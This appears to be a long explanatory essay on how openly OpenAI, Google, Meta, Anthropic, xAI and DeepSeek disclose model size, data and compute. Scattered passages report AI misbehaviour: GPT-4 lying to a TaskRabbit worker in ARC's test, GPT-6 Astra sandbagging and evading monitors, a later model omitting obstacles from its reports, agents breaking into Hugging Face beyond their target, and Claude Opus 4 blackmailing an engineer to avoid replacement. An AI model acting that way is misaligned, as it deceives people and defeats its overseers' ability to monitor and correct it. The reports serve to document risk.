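OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 were also incomplete. Radford and colleagues did not report how long they trained GPT-2 or on what hardware. The GPT-3 paper was an improvement in both respects.

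| Item | GPT-2 paper (2019) | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Six people | 31 people | "OpenAI", with staff credits |
| Number of weights | Four models, up to 1.5 billion | Eight models, up to 175 billion | Withheld |
| Layers in the largest model | 48 | 96 | Withheld |
| Architecture | Changes from the first GPT | Changes from GPT-2 | "Transformer-style" |
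| Training data | 8 million web pages (40 GB), with the rule for choosing them | Five sources, with the share of each | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Tokens used in training | Not given | 300 billion | Withheld |
| Batch size | 512 sequences | 3.2 million tokens | Withheld |
| Learning rate | Tuned by hand, no value | 0.00006 | Withheld |
| Hardware | Not given | Type of chip, but not the number | Withheld |
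| Training compute | Not given | Given | Only as a ratio to smaller runs |
| Overlap with tests | Measured | Measured, with a bug reported | Measured, with one test dropped |
| Risks | Not covered in the paper | A section on misuse, bias and energy | A long system card |
| Weights released | Yes, in stages | No | No |

In 2023, OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-4's behaviour and risks than it had about earlier models, but much less about how it made the model. The details missing about GPT-2 mattered less because people could eventually download that model and examine it.

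Because the report omits the numbers of weights and training tokens, readers can't estimate GPT-4's training compute the way they could for GPT-3. That method, which researchers still use, multiplies the two numbers together and then by six. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applied it to a dozen small models whose developers had published both figures.

The GPT-4 report gives neither the number of weights nor the number of training tokens. A guess of 200 billion weights and 3 trillion tokens gives 3.6 × 10^24 operations, while 1 trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens gives 6 × 10^25, nearly 17 times as much. Nothing in the report favors either guess. Even the total number of weights might not be enough to estimate the operations, because in a "mixture-of-experts" model only some of the weights process each token, and *ÜberWeb* counts only those. The report's term "Transformer-style" could describe a model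 with or without this design.

The report also contains none of the hardware figures from which OpenAI had worked out the first GPT's compute.

Less than a year before the GPT-4 report, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) listed parameter counts, training tokens and training compute for GPT-3 and the largest models from Google and DeepMind. The largest of these, Google's PaLM, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Readers could use these figures to see how quickly the largest training runs were growing. The GPT-4 report gave none of them for GPT-4.

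### "We were wrong"

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with The Verge published the day after the launch. Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, quoted him as calling the reasons "self evident". He mainly cited competition, since GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build and many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but expected that to change as models became more capable of causing harm.

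When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He said that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, open-sourcing it was a bad idea, and that this would be "completely obvious to everyone" within a few years. But less than two years later, Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) reported that Altman had used that phrase about the company's openness and favoured publishing more of its research.

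The interview is more informative than the report because Sutskever was frank about competition, while the report cites both competition and safety without ranking them. The safety argument is harder to apply to everything OpenAI withheld. Releasing a dangerous model's weights would let people misuse it directly, whereas disclosing only the number of weights would not, although it might help a well-funded competitor. Sutskever didn't separate these cases. He told Vincent that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. When asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material, Sutskever did not reply.

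### How researchers reacted

The most widely shared complaint came from Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, which makes tools for exploring datasets. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) argued that people can't decide where not to use a model until they know what biases its training data contains. OpenAI's earlier choices of training data didn't inspire confidence. It had picked GPT-2's web pages by Reddit votes, then used that collection as a standard for filtering GPT-3's data. Schmidt's company had mapped a public reconstruction of the GPT-2 collection and easily found awful material in it.

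Schmidt could make that criticism because OpenAI had described GPT-2's data well enough for others to rebuild it. OpenAI gave no such description for GPT-4. The risk of such criticism also gives a company a reason to disclose less, since nobody can find embarrassing pages in a collection they can't identify.

Outsiders could test GPT-4 for bias through the API, so Schmidt overstated the problem in saying that OpenAI had made it impossible to decide where the model was unsuitable. The system card also reports some bias, including versions of the model that hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. But testers find only the problems they think to look for. Schmidt told Vincent that they wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without any experience of snow. A passenger who knew about that gap could avoid using the car in winter, without having to discover the problem on the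 road.

Other researchers objected to presenting the report as science. In Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face said it was hard to rely on results that one can't verify or replicate. Few laboratories could have afforded to replicate GPT-4 even with full instructions, but verifying a claim about contamination or energy use is much cheaper. Luccioni also wanted to know the emissions from training and how many hours the people who rated answers had worked. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, found the name "technical report" misleading because the document had no technical details. His criticism is fair for pretraining but less so for the scaling predictions and the rubric-based rewards.

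Several critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech thought the company was simply protecting its market position, which is close to what Sutskever had said. Schmidt suspected that fear of copyright lawsuits also played a part. Artists had sued Stability AI over its image generator, and Vice noted that they could check whether their pictures were in its training data because the dataset was public. This motive is plausible, but Schmidt offered no direct evidence for it.

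William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, accepted that a business may keep details of a model like GPT-4 secret but worried about the precedent. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but that companies shouldn't make these decisions alone. Whittlestone wanted independent third parties to have a greater role in examining the risks.

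### What came of the promise to involve third parties

Right after listing what the report withheld, OpenAI wrote that it was "committed to independent auditing" of its technologies. It said it also planned to give more technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. It didn't name the third parties, set a date or promise to publish their advice.

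The closest thing to an audit at that point was a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. ARC examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid shutdown. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one test, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

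ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI launched, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test that version and fine-tune the model before anyone could reach a reliable judgement, but launched the model before ARC had done either. OpenAI gave ARC access for testing, which is different from sharing the technical details it withheld.

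Fourteen months later, OpenAI had made little more public about GPT-4. The report *OpenAI* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), checked the company's disclosures about the model item by item. OpenAI received credit for describing the training stages, disclosing the filter for erotic content and naming Microsoft as the hardware's owner. It received none for the size or sources of the data, the amount of compute or hardware, the length of training or the energy used. For most of these items, the CRFM report quoted the same sentence from OpenAI's 2023 report as the reason.

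Stanford CRFM also looked for evidence that any outside organisation could inspect or search the training data, and again gave OpenAI no credit. OpenAI may still have briefed advisers privately, since it had never promised to publish the details. But it hadn't named any, so outsiders couldn't ask them what they had seen or whether OpenAI had followed their advice.

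## What does OpenAI publish now?

OpenAI writes far more about its strongest models in 2026 than it did about GPT-4, but still discloses very little about how it builds them. It has also released two smaller language models with public weights, posted hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced by a model that outsiders can't use, and begun reporting how much of its research AI does.

### The system cards of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

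OpenAI launched its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day, its fourth such document in eleven weeks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in October. All four have a section headed "Model Data and Training".

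In the GPT-6 Astra card, which is nearly 250,000 characters long, that section describes the training data in one 23-word sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that, among other things, reduces personal information. It covers the training method in one paragraph, which describes how OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think at length before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The section doesn't give the number of weights, the architecture, the number of training tokens or the training compute, so readers can't use the rule of six operations per weight per token to estimate the compute.

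The description of the data has become shorter. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* still listed three sources for GPT-5.2: public information from the internet, information from partner companies, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. The GPT-6 Astra section lists none of these, although OpenAI describes the types and quantities of data in a separate summary required by EU law.

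OpenAI gives more detail about how it trains models to be safe, as it did with GPT-4. For example, it built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trained the model to resist its indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file for the model to follow. The share of attacks that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI also tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Half of these prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps show whether the model learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only the kind it was trained on.

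OpenAI's launch posts give long lists of capability scores. *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and credited "years of research and big bets" without describing the bets. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reported that the newer model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional tasks at less than a third of the cost. Customers can check the scores and prices through the API. OpenAI says the newer model needs fewer output tokens, but outsiders can't tell how much of the saving comes from a smaller model, cheaper hardware or a lower profit margin.

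The cards are most informative about risk. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has levels called High and Critical. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by encrypting the model's checkpoints, requiring the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and monitoring its tool use, with alerts to people who can stop the work.

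OpenAI also reported unfavorable findings about GPT-6 Astra. The model controls the content of its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. This matters because OpenAI describes monitoring of written reasoning as one of its safeguards in the same card.

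The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz (2026) described in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, drawing on the newer card. In some tests, the model was better at evading such monitoring. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. It was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting this but doubted that its safeguards would be enough when it mattered most.

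If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test inspired by an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In this test, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after the post, OpenAI revised the model's system card to explain how the test related to the model's training, and added that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

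That revision is one of six in the card's dated change log. Another corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test, which OpenAI had set up wrongly. The log shows when OpenAI changed what it said, and readers can compare the scores with results from their own tests through the API, but they have no similar way to check the sentence about training data.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

The reasoning method described in the GPT-6 Astra card goes back to o1, which OpenAI introduced as a preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to write a long "chain of thought" before answering, where it works through the problem, identifies errors and tries another approach. This general kind of training rewards chains that lead to good answers.

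In its announcement, OpenAI reported o1's results on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved an average of 74% of the 2024 problems, while GPT-4o, the previous flagship, solved 12%. Two graphs showed accuracy rising with compute, one for the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and the other for the compute the model used to answer.

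Both graphs put compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Accuracy rose fairly steadily along this scale, so multiplying the compute kept adding points. But the compute axes had no numbers, so readers could not tell whether the next ten points would take twice as much compute or fifty times as much. OpenAI also did not publish the training problems, the rules for rewards or the details of the algorithm.

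This disclosure was still useful, including to competitors, because it showed that the approach worked and was continuing to improve. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and let users read its chains of thought.

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, although the announcement included a few complete chains of thought as examples. It gave three reasons for hiding the rest: user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the chains for signs of bad intentions. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can write freely. It therefore did not want to train the chains to be polite or acceptable, or to show users chains without that training.

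OpenAI's competitive reason for hiding complete chains of thought is easy to understand, because other developers could use them to train their own models by distillation. Its argument about users became weaker in August 2025, when it released two models whose complete chains anyone can read. It addressed the risk of false or harmful content in those chains by advising developers not to show them to their users.

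### The open-weight models of August 2025

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), they are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell them, including in commercial products. People dispute whether that makes them "open source".

Both are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of the larger one contains 128 small networks, called experts, and the model selects four of them for each token. As a result, it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights, about 4.4%, for any one token. This share is slightly higher than four out of 128, or 3.1%, because some parts of the model, such as the attention mechanism, process every token. The smaller model selects four of 32 experts and uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion weights.

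This design saves computation but not memory, since the computer must keep all the experts in memory. OpenAI therefore stored most of the weights in a format that takes about four bits per number. At four bits, 117 billion weights need about 59 gigabytes, compared with 234 at the more usual 16 bits, so they fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes, so a good laptop can run it.

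The model card says that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. With that figure, outsiders can estimate its compute as OpenAI did for the first GPT. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and if the chips did useful work a third of the time, the calculation is:

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.33 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations

That is about eight times the compute of GPT-3 and two and a half times that of Olmo 3. At the $2 per chip-hour that the Olmo team assumed, the run would have cost $4.2 million. The compute estimate assumes a utilisation of a third, and the real figure may have been higher or lower. The training section of the GPT-6 Astra card gives too little information for even a rough estimate like this.

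| Item | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026), card's section on data and training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 117 billion, with 5.1 billion used per token | Not given |
| Architecture | 36 layers with 128 experts each | Not given |
| Training data | Mostly English text, with a focus on science, technology, mathematics and code | "Diverse datasets", filtered |
| Training compute | 2.1 million chip-hours | Not given |
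| Training after pretraining | Example answers, then reinforcement learning, much as for o4-mini | Reinforcement learning to teach reasoning |

OpenAI released code for running the gpt-oss models, formatting their prompts and splitting text into tokens, but not their training code or training data. It also did not release the base models, so researchers can't compare gpt-oss before and after post-training, as others have done with Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

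Researchers can, however, study the chains of thought. In one example from the announcement, OpenAI told the model never to say the number five. The model's answers avoided the word, with some odd workarounds, but its chain of thought used it freely. OpenAI had not trained the chains directly, and it hoped that outsiders would use them to develop their own ways of detecting misbehaviour. Before the release, OpenAI tested how dangerous the larger model could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm.

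OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, with o4-mini, a small reasoning model that it sold through the API. In one place it reported "near-parity" on the main reasoning tests, and in another it wrote that gpt-oss-120b matched or exceeded o4-mini on several of them. The smaller model did about as well as the older o3-mini. So in August 2025 OpenAI was giving away models close to some of its current products, but it did not claim that they were close to o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time. Two days after releasing them, it launched GPT-5 and kept the weights private.

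In October 2025, OpenAI added gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the two gpt-oss models that classify text according to a policy the user writes. It has not released the weights of its flagship models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces that the newest ones are available through ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and the API.

### Nine publications from autumn 2026

OpenAI keeps an index of its research publications. In early November 2026, the nine newest entries dated from 21 October to 6 November. Sorted by their titles and summaries, they cover these subjects:

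| Kind | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 2 | Everyday laboratory biology; everyday tasks such as finding childcare |
| Safety | 2 | Detecting misaligned behaviour; a system card addendum |
| Security | 2 | Flaws in the Linux operating system; containing models during training |
| Use of AI in science and engineering | 3 | Brain-cell data; mathematics and physics; engineering design |
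| Training methods | 0 | None |

The entry on containing models is about isolating models from the outside world and testing that isolation by attacking it. It comes closest to covering training methods, but it doesn't explain how training makes a model more capable.

Nine entries over 17 days are a small sample, and a paper on training could have appeared the week before or after. Older entries do show that OpenAI was publishing such work in 2024. In July, it published research on "prover-verifier games", a way of making language models' answers easier to check. In October, it described a simpler way to train a type of generative model that produces an output in only two steps.

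The recent entries vary in what outsiders can do with them. A benchmark can help the whole field if its developer releases the problems, as OpenAI did with HumanEval. In the Linux project, OpenAI's system found 948 flaws that could give someone more control over a computer than they should have, and generated patches for them. Because the Linux code is public, its maintainers can examine a patch without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. The brain-cell project produced promising research leads that biologists will have to test with experiments.

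### Proofs from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). With that total, readers can see that the model solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, instead of seeing only its successes.

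OpenAI had released AI-written mathematics before. In February 2026 it shared a model's attempts at First Proof, a challenge of research-level problems. In May it announced that "an OpenAI model" had disproved a conjecture on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be the same distance apart.

Mathematics suits this kind of publication because readers can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts, or some 325, came with code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. People still have to check that the code states the theorem mathematicians care about, but that is much less work than checking the whole argument. The other manuscripts need human readers. OpenAI withdrew three of them after a day because of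 a sign error.

A few good samples of text, like those OpenAI published with GPT-2, are weak evidence of how well a model usually writes, but a correct proof of an open problem is an achievement even if the model failed at everything else.

Outsiders still can't test the model itself. They rely on OpenAI to report how many problems the model tried, what prompts it was given and how much human help it had, all of which affect how impressive the results are. They also can't give it their own problems, so OpenAI decides which questions it works on next. On 26 October, OpenAI published a post on how researchers could verify and build on its models' results, but building on a result is easier with access to the model that produced it.

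### Reports on research inside OpenAI

OpenAI has also begun to publish figures about its own staff. *How agents are transforming work* (June 2026) introduced an economics paper on the use of Codex, including inside the company. Two posts on AI research followed in September and November.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues for telling the public more. "People everywhere need to understand the likely future trajectory of frontier AI," OpenAI writes, so that they can have a say in how it develops. It calls information about risks, incidents and safeguards necessary but "not sufficient", because people also need to know how the most capable systems are developing and how they drive research inside the companies. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the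 same.

The September post describes in fair detail how OpenAI's researchers use AI. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. OpenAI classified the agents' work using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that the agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers asked for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

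Some of these numbers are easy to misread. According to the summary published with *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), agents do three days' work for each day a researcher works. The figure measures how long the agents run, and an agent can run for hours without achieving much. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that it's unclear whether the extra machine hours bring equally large scientific gains. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI acknowledged that it also had much more compute than before.

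OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. In the same post, OpenAI reported that a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

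The November post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), added a clearer measure. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) led with that average, but the variation between kinds of task matters as much. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users. These figures suggest that agents are very useful for some jobs and unreliable at others, which readers could not have learned from the word "intern".

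Outsiders can't verify these success rates. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so the rate may be rising partly because they have learned what agents are good at. OpenAI disclosed its main exclusions and described the measurements as preliminary.

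By OpenAI's own argument, the posts are good on how AI is changing research but weak on how the most capable systems are developing. In the September post, OpenAI doesn't disclose how much compute its training runs use, how quickly that amount is growing or which new methods account for the progress, all of which would help people judge where frontier AI is heading. OpenAI promised to continue its reports while protecting security and "proprietary information", but it decides what to withhold on those grounds.

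The post's most unusual figures are about a slowdown. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and on 7 August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible cyber abilities. In the training OpenAI analysed, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week, while the number used for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. This is evidence that a company may move its chips to other work when particular models are restricted, which matters for proposals to slow AI development through such restrictions.

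The percentages also imply a figure OpenAI didn't state: Astra-class models were using about a quarter of the chips in this group just before the new restrictions. If the rise of 17.2% equalled 85% of the fall of 59.2%, the other models must have had about 2.9 times as many chips as the Astra-class ones beforehand (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2). The post doesn't give the total number of chips, so that quarter could be a few thousand or a hundred thousand.

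## Did other frontier developers become less open too?

Google became less open about its strongest models from 2023, and Meta from 2025. Anthropic had never released the weights of its main models. Several Chinese companies have kept publishing weights, and American businesses now build products on them.

### Google DeepMind

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and released code for it. *Attention Is All You Need* described the design and gave the size of the models and the training time (3.5 days on eight graphics processors for the largest). OpenAI built the first GPT on this design a year later, and by the end of 2022 ChatGPT was competing with Google.

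DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, was similarly open with AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It published the method in *Nature* in 2021, released the code and weights, and later put predicted shapes for over 200 million proteins online. In May 2024, it published a paper on AlphaFold 3 but no working code, and outsiders could use the model only through a website with a daily limit. A sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to look for drugs. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code that November, but gave the weights only to academics who applied for them.

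Google also became more secretive about its language models. In 2022, it published the number of weights and training tokens for PaLM, and DeepMind did the same for its model Chinchilla. But in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2. The Washington Post reported that month that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, had told staff in February that Google would now share papers only after turning the research into products. If the February date is right, Google changed its policy, probably in response to ChatGPT, before OpenAI published its GPT-4 report.

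In April 2025, the Financial Times reported a further tightening at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists there. The scientists said that tougher vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, according to Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), which carried the story. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Extracts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mention a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

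DeepMind told the Financial Times that it was committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company added that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the changes spared researchers from working on papers that would never get approval.

Both accounts could be true. Google DeepMind's publication list for April to June 2025 includes work on prompting in languages other than English, repairing computer code, and the risks of "AI afterlives". But even a long list doesn't show which papers the company held back, and a competitor would care far more about one paper on training Gemini than about a dozen on other subjects. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), a European start-up complained that the rules would stifle progress. The extent of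 the harm depends on whether most papers appear after six months or never, and the scientists' accounts don't make clear which.

Google was also late with safety documents that spring. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that one was "forthcoming". Google still hadn't published one a week later, but it released a short model card later that month.

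Google is more forthcoming about Gemma, its family of smaller open-weight models. Its report on Gemma 3 says the largest version has 27 billion weights and Google trained it on 14 trillion tokens, which is enough to estimate that training took about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. Google doesn't provide these figures for its main Gemini models.

### Meta

Meta changed course later than Google and more visibly, because it had made openness part of its public identity. It gave the first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. From Llama 2, that July, it let businesses use the weights too. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version, with 405 billion weights, was its strongest model. The accompanying report was detailed about everything except the sources of the training text. It put the training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations,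 and readers could check this with the rule of six, since the report also gave the number of tokens:

6 × 405 billion weights × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay that open-source AI would spread the technology's benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). He also argued that Meta lost no revenue by giving its models away, because it made its money from advertising and didn't sell access to them.

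A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In a July 2025 post, he cited the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a reason to be selective about what Meta released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta had just reorganised its AI work under a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group's first model, Muse Spark, powered Meta's own apps from April 2026, but other companies could use it only if Meta chose them for a private API preview. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to "open-source future versions" (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026).

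Meta has since done so in part. News reports can seem to contradict one another about which Muse models are open, partly because "Muse Spark" and "Muse Spark Open" are different releases. This is how things stood in late October 2026:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights | How outsiders can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed | Meta's apps; at first a private API preview |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Public | Download, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
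| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September | Closed; Meta would not say whether it would release them | Meta's own services |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed | Muse Wonder through the API; both through Muse Code, Meta's coding product |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Public | Download, under Meta's own licence |

When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it had not said whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026). Three days later, it instead published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies this as the public version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already been offering as a service.

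Muse Glimmer is small enough for a home computer. Its 30 billion weights would normally take up about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta's engineers compressed it to less than 20, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported. Muse Spark Open is much larger, with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion (about 5%) for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta says it runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which have a combined terabyte of memory. The model would fit if each weight took up eight bits, for a total of 816 gigabytes, but not at the more usual 16 bits.

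Muse Spark Open came with less information than Llama 3.1. Meta's announcement doesn't describe the training data or give the number of training tokens, so readers can't use it to estimate the training compute. The model's licence is also more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. Its terms "allow many developers to use the model for free", which implies that others must pay or ask permission.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told Bloomberg that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to a summary of his remarks in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI has also cited security. It is less obvious how publishing a model's weights would harm its performance.

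Meta also has a new commercial reason to withhold its weights. It now offers its new models through a paid API and to Muse Code subscribers (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). If Meta gave away the weights, other companies could sell access to the same models for less, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open releases don't undercut Meta's revenue no longer applies to its best models.

Zuckerberg still argues for openness in general. In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an "extreme concentration of power" is safe. He also promised everyone free or affordable access to a capable AI agent, which Meta can provide without publishing any weights. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether releases met them. That would give outsiders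 some say over releases, although Meta would still choose which models to consider releasing.

### Anthropic and xAI

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published that month, the company said it generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It has always kept the weights of its main models private.

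Anthropic has been much more open about safety research. In 2022 it published "constitutional AI", a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and released a dataset of people's preferences between pairs of answers. It has also published extensive work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2025 it released software for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer. It supports small open-weight models such as Google's Gemma, because outsiders don't have the weights they would need to use it on Claude.

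Anthropic's system cards are long and sometimes unflattering. The card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a test in which the model learned from fictional emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of attempts. The same card describes the training data only by broad type, such as public web pages, licensed data and text generated by other models, and omits the number of weights and training tokens. OpenAI's cards are also detailed and leave out much the same information.

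Anthropic adopted this policy before it had a large business to protect, which makes its stated reason more believable. That reason has become harder to assess as the company has grown, because not helping others build stronger models also protects its revenue, and its own releases now push competitors to keep up. Unlike OpenAI, though, Anthropic did not start out releasing its main models openly and then stop.

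Elon Musk's company xAI publishes the weights of its models once it has better ones. In March 2024 it published the weights of Grok-1, a base model with 314 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, but not the training data. In August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4, it published the weights of Grok 2.5 under a stricter licence that forbids using the model to train other models. Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Researchers can still learn a lot from a year-old model, and xAI gives up little revenue by releasing it.

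### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company funded by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. It also published the reward rules and details of the algorithm used to train R1. OpenAI had withheld the equivalent details for o1.

In an experimental version called R1-Zero, the model earned a reward for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. For each problem it wrote a group of answers, and the training program compared each answer's reward, r, with the others in the group:

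advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

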